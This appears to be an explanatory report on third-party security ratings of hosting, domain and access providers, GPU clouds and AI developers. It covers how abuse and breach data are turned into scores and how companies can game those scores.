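# Third-party security scorecards for AI developers and cloud compute providers, and how they can be gamed

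## What is a security scorecard, and why rate AI developers and cloud providers?

A security scorecard is a rating of an organisation's security, published or sold by a third party. Two American firms, BitSight and SecurityScorecard, sell ratings of companies of all kinds. They collect data about a company's computer systems and turn it into a number or a letter grade, much as a credit bureau does for a borrower. Other scorecards cover a single industry. *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers* (Noroozian, Korczyński and colleagues, 2016) ranked Dutch companies that rent out servers for websites and email, because the police wanted to know which were the worst. ClusterMAX grades GPU clouds, which rent out processors for training and running AI models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades AI developers on their safety practices. None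 of the nine developers it covered scored above a C+, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

Hosting companies, cloud providers, access providers and domain name registries are Internet intermediaries, whose services other people use to reach the Internet or act on it. AI developers are not usually counted as intermediaries, but they share two problems with them. Customers cannot see how secure these companies are, and much of the harm from a failure falls on someone else.

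### Why customers cannot judge and providers underinvest

A person choosing a web host can compare prices easily, but comparing security is harder. *Security Reputation Metrics* (Korczyński and Noroozian, 2023) describes this as information asymmetry, in which the provider knows a good deal about how well it protects its service and the customer knows very little, so the customer decides on price, or on bandwidth for a broadband line.

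Economists often use the used-car market to illustrate what happens when buyers cannot judge quality. Anderson and Moore's *Information Security Economics* describes a town with 100 used cars for sale, of which 50 are sound and worth $2,000 each and 50 are "lemons" worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. Buyers might offer the average, $1,500, but no owner of a sound car will sell at that price, so the sound cars leave the market and the price drops to about $1,000. Security products have the same problem, since a buyer who cannot tell a good $20 antivirus program from a poor $10 one might as well buy the cheaper one. Anderson and Moore add that software can be worse than used cars in one respect, because even the vendor may not know how secure its product is.

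Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, see the same danger among AI developers. A careless developer can skip costly precautions and still make claims similar to a careful one's. Outsiders have trouble telling them apart because many of the details that matter are confidential, often for good reason, and take an expert to interpret.

Better-informed customers would solve only part of this, because the victim of a phishing page, a fake site that collects passwords, has usually never done business with the company that hosts it. Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical failings do. Writers on the subject have long compared insecurity to pollution, since someone who connects an insecure computer to the Internet bears only part of the cost, as does someone who burns coal.

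In Anderson and Moore's best example, American banks generally had to refund a disputed card transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks could usually dismiss complaints by telling customers that they were mistaken or lying. Yet the British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud, perhaps because their staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously and grew careless. This suggests that security budgets are a poor basis for rating companies.

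An AI developer has a stronger motive than a web host to secure its systems, because the data most worth stealing is its own. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and estimated that running such a model cost under half a cent for about 750 words. A thief therefore gets an expensive asset that is cheap to run, and can use it without restrictions or monitoring. The developer will take its lost investment into account, but has less reason to consider the harm a thief could do to other people, which RAND thinks could in future become a matter of national security. If it considers only its own loss, it will spend too little on security.

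Scorecards are one proposed remedy. By making providers easier to compare, they could help customers pay for the more secure one and help regulators decide which providers to press. This works only to the extent that the scores reflect actual security. Anderson and Moore report that some earlier schemes for evaluating security products were so poorly run that "approved" products were less secure than products chosen at random.

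### Indicators, protection and gaming

People want to know how well a company is protected, meaning how hard and costly it is for an attacker to do real harm. Raters can't observe this directly, so they infer it from indicators they can count, such as unpatched servers, certificates or phishing pages.

Gaming means raising a score without a matching gain in protection. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) gives the example of a student who can raise an exam mark by either studying or cheating, but gains knowledge only by studying.

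The line between improvement and gaming is harder to draw than the exam suggests. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) formalizes the distinction. Y is the quality that a rater cares about, and Ŷ is the rater's prediction of Y, based on features X that the rater can see. The rated party learns the rule and changes its features in whatever way gains it the most after costs. The change is improvement if it raises Y, and gaming if it changes Ŷ but leaves Y the same.

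In their example, a software company screens job applicants partly on contributions to open-source projects, and applicants who find out contribute more. This improves the applicants if contributing makes people better programmers, but not if good programmers merely happen to contribute more. The correlation between contributions and skill can look the same in both cases, so the employer cannot tell from past data alone which is true. Similarly, a scorecard indicator may predict break-ins well while nobody is trying to influence it, but stop doing so once companies work on the indicator itself.

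To judge a whole rating rule *f*, Miller and colleagues compare average quality before and after the rated parties respond to it:

I(*f*) = E[Y after the response to *f*] − E[Y before]

The rule counts as encouraging improvement when I(*f*) is above zero, and as encouraging gaming otherwise. Because I(*f*) is an average, a scorecard can pass this test even if some of the companies on it cheat.

A rater doesn't have to drop every indicator that is a symptom of protection rather than a cause of it. Miller and colleagues show that, in their model, a rule based only on a symptom can still produce improvement, provided that changing the cause and the symptom together takes less effort than changing the symptom alone. Suppose a rater counts outdated servers. If the easiest way to lower the count is a proper routine for updating every machine, companies will adopt the routine. If hiding the servers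 from the scanner is easier, they will hide them.

Miller and colleagues also prove that designing a rule that brings about improvement is as hard as working out cause and effect. Knowledge of cause and effect is limited in security, and Korczyński and Noroozian list the incomplete understanding of what causes online abuse among their field's open problems.

Correcting a rater's mistake fits the formal definition of gaming, because the score rises while protection stays the same. It needs separate treatment because the old score was wrong. For example, Noroozian and colleagues point out that when a small firm rents capacity inside a larger company's network, a rater may attribute the small firm's abuse to the larger company. If the larger company gets the entry removed, its score becomes more accurate.

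Rated companies have fought for the right to do this. "Their methodologies are proprietary", JPMorgan's information security chief, Rohan Amin, complained of the raters in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Firms Issue Principles for Cyber Risk Ratings Used by Insurers* (2017). That year more than two dozen companies agreed on a set of principles through the US Chamber of Commerce. Under these principles, set out in *Principles for fair and accurate security ratings* (Voci, 2022), a rated organisation may see its rating and the data that change it, challenge the result and supply corrections, whether or not it is the rater's customer. BitSight and SecurityScorecard both signed up. An appeals process does tend to skew ratings in companies' favour, since few will appeal against an error that helps them.

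### Where the evidence comes from

A rater can gather evidence from three places, the cheapest of which is the open Internet. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, commercial raters scan a company's public machines for outdated operating systems and open ports (the numbered channels through which a computer accepts connections), and search criminal forums for its stolen data. They typically do this without the company's knowledge. A rating built only from such material is called an outside-in rating. It requires no permission, which is how SecurityScorecard can rate more than 12 million organisations, but a scan reaches only the systems that face the Internet.

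Documents give more information about a company's internal practices. They include the policies that a company publishes, and attestations, in which an auditor or certifier states that the company meets a standard. Common attestations are SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. In one example of a policy review, the Future of Life Institute's index compares the safety frameworks of five large AI developers and criticizes some for lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority to decide. The weakness of documents is that a company can write down more than it does.

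The remaining source is hands-on testing, for which the company gives the assessor access. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested AI models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that the two institutes found safety problems that the developers then fixed before launch. Scanning a public website would not have revealed those problems. But the company has to agree to the testing, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence when it happens, what it covers and what becomes public. Most outside assessments of AI developers still rely on public information and public products.

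### Security of what, and for whom?

A host has two security jobs. It protects its customers by patching their servers and watching for intruders, and it protects everyone else from its customers by checking who they are and removing criminal content. Noroozian and colleagues describe both jobs. How much of each a host can do depends on what it sells. A customer who rents a whole machine controls all the software on it. A host that rents out only whole machines might therefore come last in a ranking by abuse because its customers are careless, even if it runs its own systems well.

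Conversely, a "bulletproof" host, which ignores all complaints about crime on its servers, may guard those servers very well. The difference between abuse and security matters even more for a GPU cloud. A developer that rents processors wants to know about tenant isolation, the barriers that keep one customer away from another's data and machines, and a list of phishing sites at the cloud's IP addresses has almost no bearing on that.

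For AI developers, "security" is ambiguous in another way. It may mean that outsiders cannot break in and copy the weights, or that safeguards such as filters and monitoring stop users from getting dangerous help from the finished product. Brundage and colleagues treat theft and deliberate misuse as separate categories of risk, and RAND's study of weight theft excludes misuse through a developer's ordinary public interface. Different teams work on the two problems, against different opponents. A model that refuses every request for help with a weapon may sit on a badly guarded server, and a model on a well-guarded server may provide that help, so a rater who has tested one kind of security has learned little about the other.

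Safeguards restrict people who use the model through its developer, but someone who has stolen the weights can run the model without those safeguards. A high score for safeguards is therefore worth less if the weights are easy to steal. If the developer has published the weights, theft no longer matters because, as RAND observes, guarding particular copies no longer has any value.

Even within its internal systems, a developer may protect some assets better than others. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, looks at the techniques and know-how behind a model, which sit in documents, chat messages and researchers' heads. It uses two parallel five-level scales, one for weights and one for know-how, with higher levels matched to more capable attackers. In its example, a developer might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights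 and level 2 on its know-how, a choice that one grade for the whole firm would hide.

### Who uses the scores

Large companies use security ratings to judge the firms they work with, and insurers consult them when deciding whom to cover, according to Reuters' *US banks, corporations establish principles for cyber risk ratings firms* (2017). Buyers also check them before a merger. SecurityScorecard says New York's financial regulator uses ratings in its supervision. In the Netherlands, the consumer and markets authority and the public prosecutor joined the police in the project to rank hosts.

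Investors also see these ratings. Glass Lewis' *BitSight Cybersecurity Ratings are now included in our public company Proxy Paper* announced that the firm, which advises shareholders on how to vote, would include BitSight's data on more than 20,000 companies in its research reports. *Glass Lewis Highlights Cybersecurity Rating in Proxy Papers* (2023) notes that many investors have little expertise in cybersecurity. This gives them a reason to want a rating, but it also means they may not check how it was produced.

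According to JD Supra, a company can lose a contract because a competitor has a higher security rating, and can lower its yearly insurance premium by raising its own. For AI developers, these financial effects are mostly still to come. Brundage and colleagues expect a good audit to help a developer win business, especially from governments and regulated industries, and to give insurers the data they need to offer cover that some now refuse. A customer or underwriter who relies on a score will reward a gamed one as readily as an honest one. Korczyński and Noroozian warn that coordinated criminals can game the measures used for hosts and other intermediaries.

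## How are hosting, access and domain name providers scored?

Noroozian and colleagues published every step of their ranking of Dutch hosts, which makes it a good example of how researchers build a scorecard for intermediaries. They decided which companies to rank, collected abuse reports, matched each report to a company, divided each company's total by its size and combined the results into one list. Each step involved a choice that could move a company up or down.

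### Matching abuse to a provider

Korczyński and Noroozian point out that nobody keeps an authoritative list of hosting companies, even for a single country. Noroozian and colleagues started from autonomous systems, the separately run networks that together make up the Internet, and treated every network with addresses in the Netherlands as a Dutch host. Researchers often do this, but some of these networks belong to banks, universities or broadband companies. The method also attributes abuse on a reseller's service to the larger company whose network the reseller uses. Shared networks are common, and *Inferring the Security Performance of Providers from Noisy and Heterogenous Abuse Datasets* (Noroozian, Ciere and colleagues, 2017) reports an average of seven organisations per network.

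WHOIS records, which show who registered a block of addresses, identify the responsible company more precisely, and later studies from the same group at Delft University of Technology switched to them. But the records have no standard format, and one company can appear under several names that are hard to connect. For example, the Dutch host Leaseweb also appears as "Leaseweb Asia Pacific" and under what looks like the name of a single server. Another problem is that Cloudflare and similar services relay traffic for other people's websites, which hides the companies hosting those sites.

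To measure abuse, Noroozian and colleagues used eight lists of bad domains and addresses from 2014. The sources included the Dutch police and StopBadware, a non-profit that collects malware reports. The longest list had 15,204 entries and the shortest had 50, and 93% of all entries appeared on only one list. A host that looks clean on one list may look bad on another, and a crime that no list covers doesn't affect any host's score. Some entries were also wrong, such as microsoft.com and msn.com, which were presumably listed because infected machines contact those sites to check their internet connection.

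On shared hosting, hundreds of websites can use one IP address, so a rater who counts bad addresses would treat fifty hacked sites at the same address as one incident. Noroozian and colleagues instead counted each distinct pair of domain and address. The choice made little difference, since 16 of the 20 worst hosts were still among the worst 20 when they counted addresses.

### Dividing by size

A host with a million websites will usually have more hacked ones than a host with a thousand, even if it is more careful. Raters correct for this by dividing the number of incidents by some measure of size, usually the number of IP addresses, which is easy to look up.

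Suppose hypothetical provider A had 120 incidents over 40,000 addresses, or 3 per 1,000, and provider B had 60 over 10,000, or 6 per 1,000. B looks twice as bad even though it had half as many incidents.

Now suppose B sells shared hosting and has 100,000 domains on its addresses, while A mostly rents out whole machines and has 50,000. Per 1,000 domains, A has 2.4 incidents and B has 0.6, so A looks four times as bad as B. Noroozian and colleagues also used a third measure, the number of addresses that host websites. If A has 8,000 of these and B has 5,000, A looks only slightly worse than B.

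| Measure of size | A (120 incidents) | B (60 incidents) | Looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP addresses | 3.0 per 1,000 | 6.0 per 1,000 | B |
| Addresses with websites | 15.0 per 1,000 | 12.0 per 1,000 | A |
| Hosted domains | 2.4 per 1,000 | 0.6 per 1,000 | A |

All three measures of a company's size are biased. Dividing by all addresses favours large companies, because they tend to hold many addresses with no website. Dividing by addresses with websites distorts the comparison for companies that put many sites on each address. Dividing by domains is fairer to these shared hosts, but it underestimates the size of a company that gives each customer a name under its own domain, such as customer.example.com, because all those customers count as one domain.

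With the real Dutch data, the choice of measure changed the ranking considerably. Only 7 of the 20 worst hosts in the combined ranking were also among the worst 20 under each of the three measures alone.

### From rates to one ranking

A rater can't simply add a phishing rate to a malware rate, because the lists behind them differ so much in length. Noroozian and colleagues instead ranked providers by each rate, which gave three rankings for each list of abuse. They then combined the rankings with a Borda count, a voting method that gives points for each place. The worst provider in a ranking gets the most points, and the provider with the highest total is the worst overall.

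In the invented example, a provider gets 2 points for each measure on which it looks worse and 1 for each on which it looks better. A's total is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 and B's is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so A is worse overall. Now suppose 50 of A's incidents belong to a small reseller inside its network. After the correction, A has 70 incidents, or about 9 per 1,000 addresses with websites, and B looks worse on that measure. The totals become 4 for A and 5 for B, so the ranking flips again.

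Converting rates to ranks also hides the size of the differences between providers, so a gap of one place in the ranking can reflect a trivial difference or a huge one. The ranking also depends on the weight given to each list. When Noroozian and colleagues gave longer lists more weight, 14 of the 20 worst hosts remained in the worst 20.

They think that if two hosts are alike in size and type of business, it is safe to conclude that the one with the better score has better security practices. But they would not conclude that the worst-ranked host is negligent or criminal, because it may rent out only machines that its customers manage themselves, and then the score mostly reflects the customers' security.

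### Time to clean up

The other type of metric measures how long abuse stays online. Some break-ins are unavoidable, so Noroozian and colleagues consider removal time a better sign of a provider's attitude than the number of incidents. Removal time also doesn't need to be adjusted for the provider's size.

The two kinds of metric often disagree. Among Dutch hosts, the correlation between them was only 0.38 (1 would mean identical rankings), though only two of the lists had usable times. Some hosts had a lot of abuse but removed it quickly. The host with the worst incident score was also among the slowest to respond, and Noroozian and colleagues called it probably negligent only after seeing both results.

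Average removal times can be misleading. In *Reputation Metrics Design to Improve Intermediary Incentives for Security of TLDs*, Korczyński, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues measured how long phishing sites lasted under different top-level domains (endings such as .com and .nl). Under .nl, the average was 196 hours but the median was zero, because most sites had gone by the second check while a few stayed up for months. Medians are also unreliable when there are few incidents. Fiji's .fj had a median of 3,418 hours because of one site.

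Leaving out sites that are still online when a study ends causes a more serious error. Their removal times are unknown, and excluding them makes slow providers look fast. In a study by Korczyński and colleagues, the .tk phishing sites that had gone offline by the end had a median time online of 37 hours. The researchers then included the remaining sites using survival analysis, a method medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and found that about 45% of .tk phishing sites were still online after 70 days.

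How a provider responds also depends on who complains and about what. *Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) studied the internal records of a Dutch host with a bad reputation, which investigators had seized in a 2020 raid. Over nine years of operation, the host received more than 1.3 million abuse reports and sent its customers only about 9,000 notifications. It acted on reports of child abuse images and spam, but mostly neglected reports about copyright and port scanning (probing other people's computers for openings). It also paid more attention to blocklists and police inquiries, which could hurt its business, than to individual complaints. How quickly a provider removes phishing is therefore a poor guide to how it handles other kinds of abuse.

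### Infected machines per subscriber

The usual score for an Internet access provider is the number of infected customer machines per subscriber. Researchers get the data from sinkholes, which are servers that take the place of a criminal's control server so that infected machines connect to them instead. The researchers match each machine's IP address to a provider, count each provider's addresses per day and divide by its number of subscribers. A provider with 1 million subscribers and 2,000 infected addresses on a typical day would score 2 per 1,000.

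The count has to be daily because many access providers keep giving customers new addresses. Over a month, one infected machine with a new address every day would look like 30 machines.

The number of subscribers is a better measure of an access provider's size than anything available for hosts, because subscribers are the actual customers. Korczyński and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 50 access providers had around half of the world's infected machines. Infection rates at providers of similar size differed by up to a thousandfold, even within one country. Where size and national conditions are much the same, the providers' own practices plausibly explain at least part of the difference.

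### Bad domains per 10,000 registrations

Raters usually score top-level domains by the number of bad domains per 10,000 registrations. Each top-level domain has a registry, which keeps the master list of its domains, called a zone file. Where the registry shares this file, raters know the top-level domain's size much more exactly than they know a host's.

ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, commissioned a study of domain endings that do not belong to a country. Korczyński and Noroozian report that in the last quarter of 2016, the endings ICANN had introduced since 2013 had roughly ten times as many spam domains per 10,000 registrations as older ones such as .com. At the end of that year, Spamhaus, which publishes lists of spam sources, had blacklisted 51.5% of .science domains, 47.6% of .stream domains and 33.4% of .study domains.

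A ranking from two years earlier would have looked very different. Korczyński and colleagues found relatively little phishing under the new domain endings in 2014, perhaps because those domains were still expensive.

A top-level domain's score can also change dramatically depending on whether domains, web names or links are counted. Korczyński and colleagues found 17 domains under Russia's .ru with 32,596 separate web names beneath them, all part of one phishing campaign. Only six domains under Trinidad and Tobago's .tt were on the phishing list. But one of them was the link service of IFTTT, a legitimate company, and criminals had used it for 17,787 different links, so .tt looks far worse in a ranking by links than in a ranking by domains.

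Free registration had the strongest association with phishing. Korczyński and colleagues estimated that top-level domains with free registration had about 330 times as many phishing domains as the rest, after adjusting for size and other differences. But only five top-level domains offered free registration, and one company, Freenom, ran them all, so the figure may partly reflect how Freenom ran its business. Top-level domains that restricted who could register, such as .pharmacy, had about 60% less phishing than comparable unrestricted ones.

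Korczyński and colleagues do not regard any of these scores as a measure of a registry's security performance. Registrars, which sell the domains, and hosts, which run the websites, also affect the scores.

### Measuring domain abuse in 2025 and 2026

ICANN (2025) offers a dashboard called Domain Metrica, which combines zone files and registration data with several public and commercial blocklists. It shows how many domains are listed for phishing, malware or controlling botnets, which are networks of infected machines. Domain Metrica does not detect abuse itself, and ICANN warns against using it to decide who is responsible for an incident. ICANN says registries and registrars can see which of their own domains are listed, while other users can see only totals.

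The rankings are still unstable. ICANN found that the order of top-level domains changed with the combination of blocklists and with the time window. A single list has gaps, but several lists contradict one another. In response, ICANN reviews its lists every year and lets users choose the time window. This allows careful comparison, but it also lets a registry quote whichever window suits it.

Country-code domains are also harder to score because many of their registries do not share zone files. ICANN either lets these registries report their own size or estimates it. The rate depends on both size and the number of incidents, so an error in either distorts it.

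Raters also need to agree on what counts as abuse. The DNS Abuse Institute's *DNS Abuse Measurement Challenges* (2024) defines it as malware, botnets, phishing, pharming (redirecting people to fake websites), and spam that delivers any of these. Some of the spam behind the .science figure might not meet this definition.

In 2026 the consultancy Interisle presented a study to ICANN's committee of government representatives. The study identified 88% of the registrations at one registrar as malicious, and found many registries and registrars where the share was above half. CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals and What It Does Not* objected that adding blocklists produces more listings, but not a more accurate count of the domains a registrar should suspend. For example, if a criminal abuses one page on a service with thousands of innocent users, the service's domain counts against its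 registrar, even though suspending it would be wrong. This is a good reason to distrust small differences between registrars, but it is unlikely to explain a figure of 88%.

Phishing is hard to count on services that give each user a subdomain, a name under the service's own domain. The DNS Research Federation compared three counting methods, which gave different results, and noted that there is no standard way to measure the many attacks that use these services.

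Some newer data separate cases that older scores lumped together. CircleID's *ICANN’s New Data Sharpens the Picture of DNS-abuse Enforcement* describes figures for August 2025 to July 2026 that distinguish allegations from complaints that ICANN's staff consider actionable. The figures also distinguish domains that criminals registered from legitimate domains that criminals hacked. A registrar can fairly suspend a domain that a criminal registered, but cleaning up a hacked website is mainly a job for its host or owner.

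### How much of a score is the provider's own doing?

Even a perfect count of incidents would not show how hard a provider tries. Tajalizadehkhoob, Böhme and colleagues (2017), in *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?*, asked whether a few careless hosts cause most phishing or whether the industry's structure does. They collected data on 45,358 hosts and tried to predict how many phishing domains each had in 2015 from four facts:

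- how many IP addresses it held
- how many of those addresses had domains on them
- how many domains it hosted
- what share of its domains sat on shared addresses

These four facts describe a host's size and type of business, and none of them measures security directly. Together they explained 84% of the variation in phishing counts. The number of IP addresses alone, the usual measure of size, explained only 22%. On a second set of phishing data, the four facts explained 80%.

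Dividing a host's phishing count by its number of addresses gives too much credit to hosts with many addresses. When Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues used the number of addresses as their only measure in the same study, a host with ten times as many addresses had only about 3.3 times as much phishing. A rater who divides by addresses assumes it should have ten times as much. It is fairer to compare a host's actual count with the count that the full model predicts for a host of its kind.

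More than half of the hosts had no phishing domains, and one had 11,455. With a range that wide, any good measure of size will explain most of the variation. Two hosts of the same size may still differ severalfold, and customers and regulators need to compare hosts of the same size. The remaining 16% of the variation is therefore not quite an upper limit on how much security matters. It also includes the effects of attackers' preferences and errors in the data, so not all of it is due to security.

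To find out what explained the rest of the variation, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues picked 105 hosts and matched each with a "statistical twin", the host most similar to it on the four facts. They then collected details that would have been impractical to gather for every host, such as prices and the share of sites using WordPress, a program for running websites. Hosts with more WordPress sites and more popular websites had more phishing, and hosts with higher prices had slightly less. These details explained 77% of the variation left among the twins. That figure is less reliable than the 84%, because missing prices reduced the final sample to 82 hosts and the model had about 70 terms to fit.

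Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues conclude that phishing is a problem across hosting providers in general more than a problem with a few bad ones. They note that this may not hold for other crimes. For instance, botnet control servers that stay online for a long time may well cluster at a few bad hosts.

### Do better-kept websites suffer less abuse?

Shared hosting is the best place to test whether a provider's security practices matter, because the provider controls most of the software. In *Herding Vulnerable Cats*, Tajalizadehkhoob, van Goethem and colleagues (2017) scanned 442,684 domains at 1,259 shared hosts in 82 countries and recorded 15 indicators for each domain. Six showed whether software was up to date, including the web server and the content management system (a program such as WordPress). The other nine covered security settings, such as whether a site protects its cookies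 from malicious scripts.

Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues first showed how easily a single indicator can mislead. Hosts with more outdated content management systems had more phishing, which suggests that updating helps. But once the researchers accounted for how many sites used such a system at all, outdated systems were associated with less phishing. The first result arose because sites with a content management system are more complex and attract more attacks, whether or not the system is up to date.

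They therefore stopped treating the indicators as direct causes of abuse and used factor analysis, which psychologists use to infer traits such as intelligence from many test answers. The method groups indicators that tend to rise and fall together and treats each group as the sign of one hidden factor. This produced four factors, which together accounted for 62% of the variation in the indicators.

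The next step was to measure how much each factor depended on the host and how much on webmasters, who run the individual sites. If the host controls a factor, sites at the same host should be similar on it. The table shows how much of the variation between sites depended on their host. It also compares the expected phishing at the worst and best 10% of hosts on each factor, with everything else equal.

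| Factor | Variation due to the choice of host | Phishing at worst 10% compared with best 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Content security | 8% | Less than 1.5 times |
| Webmaster security | 7% | More than 2 times |
| Web infrastructure security | 27% | No clear difference |
| Web application security | 20% | More than 4 times |

Web infrastructure means the web server, encryption and remote login software. Hosts had the most influence over it, but it had no clear link to phishing once the model included the other factors. A scorecard focused on outdated servers would therefore measure something that hosts control but that makes little visible difference to phishing. Web application security covers content management systems, the programming language PHP and the control panels customers use to manage their sites. Hosts had a good deal of influence over it, and it was linked to a large difference in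 phishing.

The fourfold difference probably overstates what updating can achieve. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues gave a site the lowest mark for outdated software, a middle mark for current software and the highest for having no such software. A host could therefore score well because few of its customers used WordPress. They also gave the middle mark to software that hid its version number, and a webmaster can hide the number without updating anything. Conversely, one Dutch host fixed security holes in its customers' software without changing the version number, so its sites looked outdated when they were not.

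Size alone explained 71% of the variation in phishing. The four factors explained 19% of what was left, and 10% for malware. Practices that a scanner can detect seem to be related to abuse, but most of the differences between hosts of similar size remain unexplained.

### Estimating a hidden level of performance

Noroozian and colleagues (2017) instead start from the abuse and try to infer how secure each provider is. They use item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates a student's ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. They treat hosting providers as the students and lists of abuse as the questions.

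The model assumes that the number of incidents for host *n* on list *j* varies randomly around an expected value λₙⱼ (a Poisson distribution), where

ln(λₙⱼ) = γⱼ + xₙ·β − αⱼθₙ

The terms are as follows:

- γⱼ is the general level of list *j*, since some lists are much longer than others.
- xₙ is a set of five measures of the host's exposure to attack: its addresses, its addresses with domains, its domains, and the numbers of addresses and domains in shared hosting. β holds the weight of each measure, which is the same for all lists.
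- θₙ is the host's hidden security performance. The average host has a θ of 0, and about 95% of hosts lie between −2 and 2.
- αⱼ is always positive and shows how strongly performance affects list *j*.

The minus sign means better performance lowers the expected number of incidents. If θ rises by 1, the expected count is multiplied by e to the power −αⱼ. On the list where performance mattered least, α was 1.80, so a host with a θ one point higher should have about 83% fewer incidents than an otherwise identical host.

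Noroozian and colleagues applied this model to 32,822 hosts and seven lists from 2015, five of malware and two of phishing. To test it, they left out one list, estimated each host's performance from the other six and used those estimates to predict the counts on the missing list.

| List left out | Explained by exposure | Explained by exposure and performance | Share of the remainder that performance explained |
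|---|---|---|---|
| Malware 1 | 78% | 98% | 93% |
| Malware 2 | 86% | 95% | 64% |
| Malware 3 | 83% | 99% | 98% |
| Malware 4 | 89% | 96% | 65% |
| Malware 5 | 85% | 96% | 79% |
| Phishing (APWG) | 70% | 75% | 19% |
| Phishing (Phishtank) | 83% | 89% | 40% |

The model explains 75% to 99% of the variation, but exposure accounts for most of that, so the last column is the better test of the performance estimate. The estimate predicts malware very well and phishing much less well. Noroozian and colleagues suspect this is because five of their seven lists contained malware, and they suggest estimating performance separately for each type of abuse.

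The test is also easier than it looks because the lists overlap. Between 32% and 99% of the domains on each list appeared on at least one other list, so the model had often already used some of the incidents it was supposed to predict.

The label "security performance" for θ is also questionable, because θ captures anything that makes a host's counts consistently high or low after allowing for exposure. The twins in *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?* suggest that the popularity of a host's websites and the number of WordPress sites have this effect, but the model's measures of exposure include neither. A careful host could therefore get a poor score because it has many WordPress customers. Criminal hosts could also get a good score by keeping their addresses off the lists.

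The model often has almost no evidence about small hosts. Only 34% of the hosts appeared on any of the seven lists. Noroozian and colleagues estimated that a domain had a 0.25% chance of appearing during the year, so a host with *n* domains would have no incidents with probability (1 − 0.0025)ⁿ. For 100 domains, that is 78%, so a clean record reveals very little about the security of a host that size.

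Unlike an ordinary ranking, the model includes a measure of uncertainty for each host's estimate. The standard deviation was above 0.5 for about two thirds of hosts, which is large on a scale where nearly all hosts lie between −2 and 2. Large hosts have enough incidents for a meaningful comparison, but the estimates for most small hosts are too uncertain to distinguish them reliably.

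## Do outside scans of a company predict breaches?

BitSight and SecurityScorecard ratings carry some information about which companies attackers are likely to break into, which is mainly what their customers want to know. In one comparison with insurance records, companies with the worst BitSight ratings had almost five times as many incidents as those with the best. But breaches are rare, so most companies with bad ratings don't have one in any given year.

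### From a company's name to a grade

A rater first has to work out which parts of the Internet belong to the company. *Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) describes how BitSight did this in 2015. A researcher started from the company's main website, looked up the company's industry and number of employees, and found its subsidiaries in news reports and financial filings. The researcher then searched Internet routing data and address registries for blocks of IP addresses belonging to the company or its subsidiaries, and a colleague checked the result. BitSight had mapped 1.8 billion addresses this way and could observe almost 37,000 organisations.

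Some of this work can be automated. A patent document, *Information technology security assessment system*, describes searching a registry for variations of a company's name, looking up the address behind its website and probing the addresses around it.

BitSight scanned 250 ports about once a month, looking for expired certificates, known bugs in encryption software and services that should not be open to the public. For example, Edwards and colleagues class telnet as risky because it sends passwords unencrypted, but they class SSH, which does the same job with encryption, as reasonable.

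Other data show problems that already exist inside the company. BitSight obtained records of infected machines in 120 botnets, partly from sinkholes. It also collected the addresses of computers sharing files over BitTorrent, because many of those files contain malware. Raters also include any stolen passwords or documents they find on criminal websites, although the American Bankers Association's *Security Ratings* (2019) points out that these may be found too late to prevent anything.

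The rater then weights and combines all these findings using a formula it doesn't disclose. BitSight scores companies from 250 to 900, where higher is more secure, and SecurityScorecard grades them from A to F. FICO, the credit-scoring company, claims more for its Cyber Risk Score, which is supposed to measure a company's chance of a data breach in the next 12 months, according to Krebs on Security (2018).

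Raters refresh some of their data daily or weekly. According to JD Supra, a company's rating can change quickly if, for example, its data turns up for sale.

### Disputing a finding

The US Chamber of Commerce principles, which let companies see and challenge their ratings, are modelled on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the American law on consumer credit reports.

Suppose a retailer's rating drops because of an outdated server that belongs to a subsidiary the retailer sold last year. The retailer sends the rater proof of the sale. According to Voci, the rater should mark the rating as disputed, keep the documents confidential, and correct the rating promptly once it has verified the proof.

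The principles set no deadline and require no independent arbiter, so the rater judges complaints about its own work. Forrester's *Cybersecurity Risk Ratings Are Here To Stay* reports that companies find the process tedious and resent how much power the raters have over the outcome.

Under the principles, raters should also validate their methods, warn customers before changing them, and avoid publicizing individual companies' ratings. But the Chamber is not neutral, since in October 2018 it teamed up with FICO, which supports the principles, to score more than 2,500 American companies.

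### Predicting incidents from the outside

In 2015 Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, in *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, tested whether outside data could predict incidents up to a year ahead. They used 258 measurements of each organisation's network:

- five kinds of misconfiguration, such as untrusted website certificates
- 180 daily counts of the organisation's addresses on blocklists, covering spam, phishing and scanning for 60 days each
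- 72 statistics on how those counts rose and fell
- the size of the network

Researchers trained a machine-learning program on the earlier half of about 1,000 security incidents from 2013 and 2014, together with a random sample of organisations that had no reported incident, and then tested it on the later half. At one setting, the program flagged 90% of the organisations that went on to have an incident and 10% of the others.

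The length and frequency of an organisation's bad periods on the blocklists were more informative than the number of its addresses listed. This fits the view that how quickly a host removes abuse is a better sign of its attitude than how much abuse it has. Misconfigurations were poor predictors alone, but adding them to the other measures improved the predictions.

The test was probably easier than predicting breaches among a typical firm's suppliers. The victims were prominent enough for someone to report the incident, while the comparison group came from a list of 2.9 million holders of address blocks, many of them presumably small and obscure. Many of the incidents were attacks on websites, and the data sometimes listed an organisation other than the one attacked. When hackers defaced the website of Mansfield, Ohio, Liu and colleagues counted the whole network of Linode, the cloud company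 that hosted the site, as the victim.

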